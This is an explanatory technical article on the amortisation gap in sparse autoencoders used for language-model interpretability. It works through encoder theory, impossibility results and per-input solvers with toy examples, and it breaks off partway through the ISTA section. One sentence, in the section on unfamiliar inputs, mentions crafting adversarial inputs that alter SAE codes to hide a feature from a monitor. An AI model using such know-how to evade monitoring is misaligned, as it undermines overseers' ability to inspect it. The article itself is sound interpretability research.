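# The amortisation gap in sparse autoencoders, and how far it explains their failures on unfamiliar inputs

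## What does a sparse autoencoder's encoder do, and what is the amortisation gap?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each layer of a language model produces a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a fragment of one). Single entries of this vector seldom mean anything on their own. An SAE represents the whole vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable feature of the input, such as the text being in French or a line of code containing an error.

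The SAE's encoder picks the directions and their strengths in a single quick pass. Slower procedures that search for the best choice separately for each input can often find a better one. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's choice falls short of the best one, and it is one possible explanation for why SAEs perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

### Activations as sums of features

SAEs rest on the assumption that an activation y is a weighted sum of feature directions:

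y = Dz

The columns of the matrix D are the directions, or atoms, and D is the dictionary. The vector z, called the code, lists how much of each feature is present. Nearly all of its entries are zero, and the positions of the non-zero entries form the support.

Researchers generally assume that D has more columns than y has entries, so that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of M dimensions has room for only M mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more if they can overlap slightly. The obvious way to test for a feature is to take the dot product of y with its atom. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that this gives the feature's own strength plus a contribution from every other active feature, weighted by how much their atoms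 overlap. These extra contributions appear even when D is exactly right.

For example, suppose activations have two entries and there are three atoms of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then y = (1, 0) and its dot products with the atoms are 1, 0 and 0.6, so feature 3 scores 0.6 although it is absent. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, then y = (1, 1) and the scores are 1, 1 and 1.4, so feature 3 scores highest although it is still absent.

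Good inference has to discount such scores. When y = (1, 0), atom 1 accounts for the whole activation, so atom 3 has nothing to add. Statisticians call this explaining away. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with wet grass, which might be due to rain or to a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence for rain, and because rain would account for the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely, even though nobody has learned anything new about the sprinkler itself.

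### The encoder and its slower rival

A standard SAE computes its code s and its reconstruction ŷ as follows:

s = σ(Wy + b)

ŷ = Ds + c

Here W is a matrix of encoder weights, b and c are offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each coordinate of s, together with its atom, is called a latent. Training uses gradient descent to adjust W, b, D and c together, minimising the average of ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖s‖₁ over a large set of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, multiplied by a weight λ, and it encourages sparse codes.

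The choice of σ determines how the encoder chooses the support. A ReLU encoder keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores and discards the rest, which makes the penalty term unnecessary. In all three, each latent's score comes from a fixed linear projection, and no later step revises it to account for what the other latents have already explained. TopK compares the scores only to rank them. In the toy case with y = (1, 1), the absent feature would rank first if the encoder weights were copies of the atoms.

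Training can improve on copying the atoms into the rows of W. It can tilt the rows away from the atoms to reduce the cross-talk, or lower an offset until the spurious 0.6 disappears, though an offset that low would also set feature 3 to zero when it is really present at strength 0.5. Generally, no setting of W and b could return the right code for every input.

Sparse coding is older than the SAE and has no encoder. With the dictionary held fixed, it finds the code for each input by solving

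minimise over s: ½‖y − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁

A typical solver starts from s = 0 and improves the code in small steps, each based on the part of y that the current code fails to explain. This process produces explaining away automatically. For y = (1, 0) and λ = 0.1, the solution in the toy case is (0.9, 0, 0), with feature 3 correctly at zero. However, the solver has to run a new optimisation for every activation, while an SAE needs one matrix multiplication. The SAE's approach is called "amortised" because a large amount of computation is done once, in training, and reused for all later inputs.

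### Defining the gap

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, give the cleanest definition. Write Q(s) for the sparse-coding objective above, at a given activation y and dictionary D. Then

amortisation gap at y = Q(encoder's code) − lowest possible Q(s)

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only where the encoder returns an optimal code. Averaging the gap over a dataset gives one number for an SAE. For the toy activation (1, 0) with λ = 0.1, a ReLU encoder that uses the atoms as its weights and has no offsets returns the code (1, 0, 0.6). This code has a loss of 0.34, and the lowest possible loss is 0.095, so the gap is 0.245.

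Both terms must use the same dictionary and the same objective. For a TopK encoder, the fair comparison is with the best reconstruction that any k atoms can give. Finding that reconstruction is intractable in general, so experimenters compare against a good solver instead. The solver's loss is at or above the true minimum, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap.

A more serious problem is that the code with the lowest loss may not be the correct one. In the earlier example, y = (1, 1) has the true code (1, 1, 0), which reconstructs y perfectly and incurs a penalty of 2λ. The code (0.25, 0, 1.25) also reconstructs y perfectly, but its penalty is only 1.5λ. An encoder that returned the true code would therefore have a positive amortisation gap, while a solver with no gap would use the third feature, which is absent from the true code.

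Two dimensions are very cramped. With more dimensions, sparser codes and less overlap, the theory of compressed sensing guarantees that the sparse solution is close to the true code. But these guarantees require the dictionary to meet certain conditions, and according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet them.

The literature uses "amortisation gap" for both quantities. Mencattini and colleagues measure a difference in loss. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a disparity between the encoder's codes and the optimal ones. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, mostly mean a difference in how well each method recovers the true code, but in an appendix they mean the difference between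 the encoder's code and the solver's. A small gap on one of these measures does not imply a small gap on another.

For recovery, the usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Experimenters generate synthetic data from a known dictionary, correlate every learned latent with every true feature across many inputs, choose the one-to-one pairing with the strongest correlations, and average their absolute values:

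MCC = (1/d) Σ |c_ij|, summed over the d matched pairs

A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. O'Neill and colleagues apply the same formula to the atoms to score the dictionary separately. MCC requires ground truth, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Because it uses the most favourable pairing, even unrelated latents score a little above zero.

Almost every result also includes L0, the number of non-zero entries in a code. Using more latents nearly always lowers reconstruction error, so a comparison between an encoder and a solver means little unless their L0 values are close.

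### Where the term came from

The idea of an amortisation gap came to SAEs from variational autoencoders (VAEs). VAEs are generative models that, like SAEs, pair an encoder with a decoder, but their encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) splits the gap between that distribution and the exact one implied by the decoder into two parts. The approximation gap arises because the chosen family of distributions, often Gaussians with independent coordinates, does not contain the exact distribution. The amortisation gap is the additional error that arises when the encoder fails to output the best member of that family. Cremer et al. measured the amortisation gap by optimising the distribution separately for each image and comparing the result with the encoder's output.

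On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats (units of log-probability) and the amortisation gap was 1.34. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the gaps were 14.75 and 37.47, so the encoder accounted for most of the error on the harder data. In another experiment, closer to the case of SAEs, they trained a VAE on MNIST, froze its decoder, and fitted a new encoder with no hidden layers. The amortisation gap was 43.22 nats. An SAE encoder differs from that design by only one simple nonlinearity, but the two objectives are too different for the same figure to apply to SAEs.

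*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) illustrates the gap by plotting the objective over a two-dimensional code for one MNIST digit. The encoder's estimate lies near the peak but not on it, while gradient ascent reaches the peak after many steps. O'Neill and colleagues cite this paper when they apply the term "amortisation gap" to SAEs.

Cremer and colleagues' figures above all come from training images, so an amortisation gap does not require unfamiliar data. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, studied the additional loss on new data when an encoder has overfitted to its training set. When they kept the decoder fixed and refitted the encoder on the test images, most of the VAE's overfitting disappeared, because the decoder had hardly overfitted. A bigger encoder may not help, because it can overfit too. Cremer and colleagues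 found that one reduced the gap on training images but overfitted, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the encoder's capacity.

Zhang and colleagues drew their training and test images from the same distribution. An SAE has a one-layer encoder and may train on billions of tokens, so overfitting in their sense is probably less of a problem than a change in the kind of input.

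### Four sources of error

A code can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the encoder, so assessing the amortisation gap requires separating those errors from the ones the encoder causes.

The amortisation gap is the error introduced by the encoder, which can choose the wrong support or choose the right support but assign poor coefficients. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied SAEs with sparsely connected dictionaries and compared the encoder with a solver called orthogonal matching pursuit. On held-out data, their supports overlapped by about 82 per cent, and the solver's relative reconstruction error was lower by 0.024. The paper attributes this improvement to the solver's refitting of the coefficients, but because the supports also differed, better selection may well have contributed too.

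Dictionary error remains even with the best possible inference, because atoms are missing or point in the wrong direction. The standard way to separate it from encoder error is the frozen-dictionary swap, in which researchers keep the trained SAE's dictionary, replace the encoder with per-input inference, and measure how much the results improve. When the same replacement is used as a working method rather than a test, it is called inference-time optimisation (ITO).

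The swap can underestimate how much error a weak encoder causes. The encoder and dictionary are trained together, and Vafaii and colleagues note that inference errors during training can damage the dictionary. The swap counts that damage as dictionary error, even though the encoder caused it.

The objective itself also causes errors. In the toy case, the solver returned 0.9 for a feature of strength 1 because the ℓ1 penalty grows with the size of each coefficient, which pulls coefficients towards zero. Even perfect inference reproduces this shrinkage. TopK avoids it, but assigns up to k latents to every input, regardless of how many features are present.

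Finally, the model y = Dz may be false. If a network stored the days of the week as points on a circle, no single direction would correspond to the day, and an SAE would have to cover the circle with several atoms. Mencattini and colleagues examine a subtler mismatch in vision models, where SAEs treat the patches of an image as independent although neighbouring patches tend to show the same object. Adding spatial dependence to the SAE improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. The synthetic data had such dependence built in, so this result shows the effect of assuming independence when that assumption is known to be false. On activations from a real vision model, the change also made features easier to interpret, but reconstruction got somewhat worse.

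### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

"Out of distribution" covers situations that put very different demands on an SAE.

In a compositional shift, known features occur together in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a minimal example with three features, where the training data contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the test data contain the pair (1, 3). A correct dictionary already has the atoms needed to represent the new pair. But feature 1 always appeared with feature 2 in training, so the encoder's score for feature 1 may partly depend on evidence for feature 2. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe per-input methods as unaffected by such a shift. This is true of the inference step, which uses only y and D, but D is itself learned from the training data and may reflect which features occurred together there.

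A new domain, such as medical notes for an SAE trained on general web text, may contain features for which the dictionary has no atom. Per-input inference cannot add the missing atoms. It can only find the best description using the existing ones, and that description may reconstruct the activation tolerably but still mean nothing. Familiar features can also appear in a new domain at unusual strengths or frequencies, in which case the encoder may also contribute to the errors.

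An attacker makes an adversarial input by searching for a small change to the input that produces a large change in the code, for instance to hide a feature from a monitor. The features, and even their combinations, may be ordinary. The attack depends on how sharply the code responds to small changes in y. A solver's output also depends on y, so an attacker can target either a solver or an encoder.

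## Can a one-pass encoder recover the right code?

A one-pass encoder cannot, in general, recover the right code, even with a perfect dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues proved that no choice of weights makes a one-layer encoder return the exact code for every sparse input. The proof leaves open whether such an encoder can still find the right support (the set of nonzero entries in the code) on nearly every input.

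### When a right code exists

When the dictionary D has more atoms than dimensions, some non-zero vectors h satisfy Dh = 0. Adding such a vector to a code changes the code but not the activation, so an activation alone never determines its code.

If codes are sparse enough, an activation can determine its code uniquely. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k non-zero entries, produced the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and D would map it to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, which requires 2k ≤ M, where M is the number of dimensions.

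Uniqueness does not yet provide a way to find the code. For that, compressed sensing relies on a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has it if every vector h with at most 2k non-zero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

This means D roughly preserves the distances between sparse codes. When δ is small enough, the true code has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all codes that reproduce y exactly, and standard solvers can find it. Random Gaussian dictionaries with N atoms have this property with high probability once M is of the order of k ln(N/k). Checking it for a particular learned dictionary is much harder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that even finding the smallest set of linearly dependent atoms is typically intractable.

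### The rank argument

O'Neill and colleagues assume this favourable setting to rule out an insoluble problem as the reason the encoder fails. There are N features, and at most k of them can be active at once, where k is at least 2. The dictionary D maps them to a vector y in M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but large enough for compressed sensing to work. The encoder computes ReLU(Wy).

Let G = WD, an N × N table whose entry g_ij is how much feature j, at strength 1, raises the score of latent i. The proof derives two incompatible facts about G.

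1. Every score passes through the M-dimensional activation, so G has rank at most M, which is less than N.
2. Present feature i alone at strength 1. Latent i must output 1, so g_ii = 1. Every other latent must output 0, and because ReLU removes negative scores, this only requires g_ji ≤ 0.
3. Now present features i and j together, both at strength 1. Latent i must still output 1, but its score is g_ii + g_ij = 1 + g_ij. Therefore g_ij = 0.
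4. The same holds for every pair, so G is the identity matrix, which has rank N. This contradicts step 1.

The third step shows why the ReLU does not help. A negative weight can keep latent i off when feature j appears alone. But when features i and j are both present, latent i is on, so the ReLU passes its score through unchanged, and the negative weight reduces a strength that should have stayed at 1.

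Even if atoms overlap, G can be the identity as long as they are linearly independent, because each latent can then have a row of W perpendicular to every atom but its own. The rows cannot all do this when there are more atoms (N) than dimensions (M).

The published proof leaves out the encoder's offsets, though O'Neill and colleagues state that the theorem generalises to include them. A small change to the proof confirms this. Adding feature j to feature i must leave latent i's output unchanged, so g_ij = 0 whatever the offset. Doubling the strength of feature i alone must double the output, so g_ii = 1. Because this version uses only latents that are on, it also covers JumpReLU and TopK encoders, which leave the scores they keep unchanged. The argument does not apply to an encoder with a hidden layer, whose scores are no longer linear in y, or to a method that refines its code over several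 steps.

O'Neill and colleagues allow strengths of either sign and require the encoder to recover only their absolute values, but their theorem also holds for non-negative codes because the proof needs only one sign per feature. Allowing both signs would permit an easier proof, since an activation and its negative have opposite scores and a ReLU encoder without offsets cannot respond correctly to both. Non-negative codes are the natural choice for SAEs, whose encoders usually output nothing else, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes non-negativity in its formal statement of how language models represent features.

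### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed code. An encoder that is off by 0.001 on a single pair of features fails this standard, just as one that gets everything wrong does. A sparse-coding solver with λ above zero also fails it, because of shrinkage. The theorem therefore does not show how large the gap is on typical inputs.

The rank of G does put a floor under the cross-talk, though a low one. Suppose every latent responds correctly to its own feature, so that the diagonal entries of G are all 1. A matrix of rank M with that diagonal must have off-diagonal entries whose mean square is at least

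(N − M) / (M(N − 1))

which is close to 1/M when N is much larger than M. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square entry is at least 0.016. A feature at full strength need only disturb an unrelated latent's score by a percent or two. One such disturbance hardly matters, but a hundred active features each contribute one.

### Recovering only the support

Lowering the offsets can remove small disturbances, and two earlier results show that this can be enough to recover the support. In *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (2017), Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues studied a ReLU encoder on non-negative codes whose non-zero strengths lie between fixed limits. They showed that the encoder recovers the support with high probability over randomly drawn codes if its rows are close to the true atoms, the atoms overlap little, and the offset is twice a bound on the average total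 cross-talk.

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proved a similar result for autoencoders that use the same weights for encoder and decoder. They also showed that gradient descent converges to a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary if the weights start close enough to it and the data are unlimited.

Neither result conflicts with the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues, who discuss both papers. The earlier proofs guarantee that the encoder recovers which latents are on (the support) but not how strongly, because an offset that suppresses cross-talk also subtracts from every latent that is on. They cover most codes drawn from a distribution, but not all codes. Both also require weights already near the right answer, and neither establishes whether SAE training reaches such weights.

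These theorems also limit how many features can be active. In Rangamani and colleagues' theorem, the number of active features, k, times the largest overlap between two atoms must be small. When atoms far outnumber the M dimensions of the space, the largest overlap is at least about 1/√M, so k has to stay well below √M, which is 64 when M is 4,096. Nguyen and colleagues impose a comparable limit for non-negative codes, and call part of it "rather restrictive" and perhaps a limitation of their analysis. For codes with random signs and an encoder that thresholds absolute values, they allow k to grow almost in proportion to M, because positive and negative cross-talk largely cancel.

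### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the same difficulty in terms of dimensions. They separate two claims that researchers often merge. Linear representation is the model y = Dz. Linear accessibility means that a fixed linear projection can read each feature back to within a tolerance ε. For N features with at most k active, the required dimensions grow as follows:

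| Readout | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Any method, including ℓ1 minimisation | of the order of k log(N/k) suffice |
| One linear projection per feature | at least of the order of (k²/log k) · log(N/k); of the order of k² log N suffice |

Linear readout and the best recovery methods can both handle exponentially more features than dimensions, but linear readout can handle fewer active features at once. The number of dimensions required grows linearly with the number of active features, k, for the best methods and nearly quadratically for linear readout.

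The quadratic term arises because cross-talk adds up across active features. If each of k active features disturbs a score by less than ε/k, the total disturbance is less than ε. Random atoms have overlaps this small once M is of the order of k² log N. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, there must be some latent whose score is disturbed by more than ε/k by each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these disturbances have the same sign, so an input containing exactly those k features shifts the score by more than ε and the readout fails.

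Adding a bias and a ReLU makes little difference. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for binary features when the readout only has to detect whether each feature is on, by applying a bias and any increasing activation function to one projection. The bound covers detection by ReLU encoders, but not by TopK encoders, because they compare latents with one another.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues use these formulas to calculate that, for a million features with 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two, which suggests that a language model could store features that a per-input method can recover but a one-pass encoder cannot.

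Those numbers come from setting the unknown constants in both formulas to 1. In their simulations of sparse recovery, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a constant of about 2 for the nonlinear case, which would raise 920 to about 1,840, still well below 4,096. The figure of 20,000 is less certain. Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound for graded strengths only when ε exceeds √5 · k^1.5/√N. For a million features with 100 active, that threshold is 2.2, more than the full strength of a feature. They say they are mainly interested in much smaller k, on the order of log N.

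The bound also has to hold for the worst set of k features, and typical sets are much easier to recover. Suppose a million atoms point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 100 random features are active at strength 1, and the encoder's rows are copies of the atoms. The cross-talk on each score then has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096) = 0.16. A threshold of 0.74 would let through roughly one of the million or so inactive features and miss about five of the 100 active ones.

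This is far better than the worst case suggests, but it depends on favourable assumptions. A feature at half strength would fall below the threshold more than nine times in ten. Features in real text also do not occur in random combinations, and if those that occur together have overlapping atoms, their cross-talk will be larger than this estimate.

### Why explaining away needs more than one projection

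The results so far assume noiseless activations. With noise, the evidence for a feature may be inconclusive, so the best answer is the probability that it is present. Vafaii and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder generally cannot compute this probability either.

In their model each feature is independently on or off, and the activation is the sum of the active atoms plus Gaussian noise. Take a feature i whose atom overlaps with some other atom without being parallel to it. Their Proposition 4.1 states that no weights w, offset b and scalar function f satisfy

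f(w·y + b) = P(feature i is present | y) for every y

The function f can have any shape, so a better nonlinearity would not help.

The reason is clearest with two features. Let p₁ be the probability of feature 2 given the activation and the presence of feature 1, and let p₀ be its probability given the activation and the absence of feature 1. The log-odds of feature 1 then increase fastest in the direction

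d₁ + (p₁ − p₀)d₂

The difference p₁ − p₀ measures explaining away, and it is negative if the atoms overlap positively. It is close to zero where feature 2's state is clear from the activation, and large in magnitude where that state is uncertain. The direction of steepest increase therefore changes with y. A function of a single projection always increases fastest along w, so it cannot reproduce this change in direction.

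Vafaii and colleagues work this out for their example of rain and a sprinkler. Each has a prior probability of 0.1. Rain adds 2 to the wetness of the lawn and 3 to that of the roof, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only. They then fit the best possible single-projection encoder numerically and compare it with the exact probabilities for a lawn wetness of 2:

| | Rain, roof half wet | Sprinkler, roof half wet | Rain, roof wet | Sprinkler, roof wet |
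|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Best single projection | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The fitted encoder does some explaining away. Its projection for the sprinkler gives the roof a negative weight, a little over a third as large as the weight on the lawn. But the negative weight is the same for every input. It is too strong when the roof is ambiguous, which makes the encoder underestimate the sprinkler, and too weak when the roof is wet.

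This example has two atoms in two dimensions, so the rank argument does not apply to it. Without noise, an encoder could recover both causes exactly. Overlap and noise are enough to make a single projection fail, even without superposition.

Cremer and colleagues split the inference error of VAEs into two parts, and the same split works in this example. Averaged over inputs, the fitted encoder's probabilities diverge from the exact posterior by 0.0216 nats. Per-input inference lowers the divergence to 0.0085 nats, the minimum possible when rain and sprinkler are treated as independent given the input. The difference, 0.013 nats, is the amortisation gap.

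According to Vafaii and colleagues, the proposition covers most common SAE designs:

- ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.
- Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is, provided that both decisions share the same weights.
- BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest scores across a whole batch during training, provided that they use a fixed threshold afterwards.
- Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, under the same condition.

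In each of these, a latent's output depends on one projection of the activation. TopK is an exception because whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores. This is a crude form of explaining away, since a strong score for rain can push the sprinkler latent out of the top k. It does not make TopK accurate, as the earlier toy case with y = (1, 1) showed.

Like O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, the proposition requires exactness at every input, including activations that would almost never occur. For typical inputs, Vafaii and colleagues prove that if the overlaps are not too strong relative to the noise, the best per-input answer that treats features as independent has a strictly lower average divergence than any single-projection encoder. Atoms of equal length meet this condition if they are shorter than two standard deviations of the noise, which makes individual features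 fairly hard to distinguish from noise. The proof shows that the average gap is positive but does not give its size.

### A new pair of familiar features

The theorems show that a one-layer encoder must make errors somewhere. A small constructed example illustrates how the training data can influence where they fall. Take three atoms of length one in two dimensions, pointing 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

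Codes are non-negative, and exactly two features are active at a time. The training data contain only the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, at varying strengths. The dictionary is perfect, and the encoder is a ReLU with no offsets and these rows:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1.155), w₃ = (0, −1.155)

The number 1.155 is 2/√3. Atom 1 has no vertical component, so it doesn't affect latents 2 and 3, which read only the vertical coordinate. Suppose the input contains feature 1 at strength a and feature 2 at strength b. Latent 2 then outputs exactly b, latent 3 has a score of −b and outputs 0, and latent 1 outputs a − b/2, or 0 if that is negative. If feature 3 replaces feature 2, latents 2 and 3 swap roles. On the training pairs, the encoder is therefore exact for latents 2 and 3 and roughly right for latent 1.

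When features 2 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the activation is d₂ + d₃ = (−1, 0). The vertical components cancel, so the scores of latents 2 and 3 are both 0, and latent 1 has a score of −1. The encoder therefore outputs zero for all three latents and detects neither feature.

The table compares this encoder with one whose rows are copies of the atoms, and with the non-negative sparse-coding solution at λ = 0.1.

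| Input | True code | Encoder above | Copies of the atoms | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ + d₂ (training) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.8, 0.8, 0) |
| d₁ + d₃ (training) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.8, 0, 0.8) |
| d₂ + d₃ (new) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.8, 0.8) |
| d₂ + 0.4d₃ (new) | (0, 1, 0.4) | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |

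The encoder activates no latents in the third row only because the two features have equal strengths. When the strengths differ, it gives the stronger feature a strength equal to the difference and the weaker one a strength of zero. Sparse coding finds the right support in every row, and its only error is shrinkage. A TopK encoder with the same encoder rows and k = 2 would select latents 2 and 3 in the third row but give both a strength of zero.

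The code (0, 1, 1) is the right answer only because strengths can't be negative. The three atoms add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three entries of a code leaves the activation unchanged. Subtracting 1 from each entry of (0, 1, 1) gives (−1, 0, 0), which also reproduces (−1, 0) but uses only one feature. If negative strengths were allowed, (−1, 0, 0) would be the sparser code, and the new pair would be indistinguishable from the opposite of feature 1.

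This cannot happen with non-negative codes. Any code with at most two active features has a zero somewhere. Subtracting from all three entries would make that zero negative, and adding to all three would activate every feature, so the code is unique. The general condition for unique sparse codes fails here because it would require four independent atoms in two dimensions.

This dictionary has three atoms in two dimensions, so by the rank argument no choice of encoder rows could be exact on every pair. But that does not mean the encoder has to fail on the new pair in particular. Encoder rows that copy the atoms find the right support for all three pairs whenever neither strength is more than twice the other. They do worse on the training codes because they get latents 2 and 3 wrong, so fitting an encoder to those codes would not favour them.

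If every active feature had strength exactly 1, both solutions could fit the training data exactly. Doubling w₁ in the encoder above makes it exact on both training pairs, and so does doubling all three copies of the atoms. On the new pair, the doubled copies return (0, 1, 1), while the other encoder still returns nothing.

In practice, an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together from reconstruction error rather than from true codes, so training need not produce these particular rows. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran their own example with three features in two dimensions, even a fully supervised SAE failed on the held-out pair, while sparse coding recovered all three features up to scale.

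## How do per-input methods find a code, and what do they cost?

Per-input methods repeatedly correct the code s, using the dot products of the atoms with the residual r = y − Ds, the part of the activation y that the current code leaves unexplained. Greedy methods add one atom at a time and stop after a fixed number of steps. Methods based on the ℓ1 penalty adjust every coefficient at every iteration, and the penalty's weight λ determines how many end up above zero.

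We can work through each method by hand using the earlier example with three atoms 120 degrees apart. The activation is y = (−1, 0), the true code is (0, 1, 1), and the one-pass encoder fitted to the other two pairs of atoms returned zero for every latent. All atoms have length one, and codes are non-negative unless stated otherwise.

### Adding one atom at a time

Matching pursuit is the simplest greedy method:

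1. Start with s = 0 and r = y.
2. Compute the dot product of every atom with r, and pick the atom with the largest.
3. Add that dot product to the atom's coefficient.
4. Subtract the same amount of the atom from r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until k steps are done.

In the example, the atoms score −1, 0.5 and 0.5. Atoms 2 and 3 tie, so suppose the method picks atom 2 and gives it a coefficient of 0.5. That leaves a residual of (−0.75, −0.43), where atom 2 scores 0 and atom 3 scores 0.75. After two steps the code is (0, 0.5, 0.75), which has the right support, but its strengths are too low.

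Further steps repair this. The third returns to atom 2 and adds 0.375, the fourth adds 0.1875 to atom 3, and the code approaches (0, 1, 1) as the residual halves each time. The implementation must be able to pick an atom again and add to its existing coefficient. *Progress Update #1* (2024), from the Google DeepMind Mech Interp Team, gives pseudocode for matching pursuit that overwrites the coefficient instead. With that version, the third step would lower the coefficient of atom 2 from 0.5 to 0.375.

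Classical matching pursuit allows negative coefficients and ranks atoms by the absolute value of their scores. It would pick atom 1 first and stop at (−1, 0, 0), the code that the non-negativity constraint excludes.

Each step reduces the squared length of the residual by the square of the chosen score, so the reconstruction never gets worse. But the chosen atoms may not be the best k, or the true ones.

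Orthogonal matching pursuit revises its earlier coefficients:

1. Start with s = 0 and r = y.
2. Pick the atom with the largest dot product with r, among those not yet chosen.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen atoms together by least squares, so that they reconstruct y as well as they can.
4. Recompute r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until k atoms are chosen.

On the example, it picks atom 2, then atom 3, and the second refit gives exactly (0, 1, 1). According to *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), refitting generally produces much sparser solutions than the plain method, but each step takes much more computation, and the plain method converges faster in wall-clock time.

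Orthogonal matching pursuit also has a recovery guarantee. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) cites a result by Joel Tropp that it finds the sparsest code whenever the atoms overlap little enough. One common form of the condition is

(2k − 1)μ < 1

where μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms, in absolute value. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the floor on cross-talk derived earlier makes μ at least 0.019, so even an ideal dictionary of that size would have this guarantee only up to 26 active features. Learned dictionaries probably contain some pairs of atoms with far larger overlaps.

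The method can still work when the condition is not met. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* derived a related condition for its sparsely connected dictionaries, and none of the trained ones came close to meeting it. Of the solvers tested, orthogonal matching pursuit still gave the best reconstructions. Another solver was a form of iterative hard thresholding, which uses the residual to correct all the coefficients and then keeps the k largest (*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, 2026). The *Expander* paper suggests that real activations are not exactly k-sparse, and that choosing one atom at a time, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, works better in that case.

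Gradient pursuit replaces the least-squares refit with something cheaper:

1. Compute the dot product of every atom with r, and add the atom with the largest to the chosen set if it is not already there.
2. Let g be the list of these dot products, with zeros for all atoms outside the chosen set.
3. Compute c = Dg, the change in the reconstruction from adding g to the code.
4. Add αg to s, where α = (c·r)/(c·c) is the step length that lowers the error most.
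5. Set any negative coefficients to zero, recompute r, and repeat.

The vector g is the direction in which the error falls fastest. Finding it takes no extra computation, because the method has already computed the dot products to choose an atom. *Comparison of some commonly used algorithms for sparse signal reconstruction* (2019) places gradient pursuit in a family of methods that differ only in the direction they choose. The GDM Mech Interp Team preferred gradient pursuit to orthogonal matching pursuit because it consists of matrix multiplications, which run well on graphics processors (GPUs). Exact least-squares solvers tend to be sequential and to access memory in patterns that GPUs handle poorly.

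In the example, gradient pursuit produces the same codes as matching pursuit, because the atom it has just adjusted always scores zero on the new residual. Gradient pursuit begins to revise earlier coefficients at the third distinct atom, so the two methods can differ from then on. A single gradient step only approximates a full refit, and setting negative coefficients to zero can undo part of the improvement.

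### Adjusting every coefficient at once

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimises the sparse-coding objective ½‖y − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁:

1. Start with s = 0.
2. Compute r = y − Ds.
3. Add η times its atom's dot product with r to every coefficient. The step size η must be at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, the table of overlaps between atoms.
4. Subtract ηλ from every coefficient, and set any that become negative to zero.
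5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the code stops changing.

In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 1.5, so η can be 2/3. With λ = 0.1, the first iteration gives (0, 0.27, 0.27) and the second gives (0, 0.44, 0.44). Each iteration covers a third of the remaining distance to (0, 0.8, 0.8).

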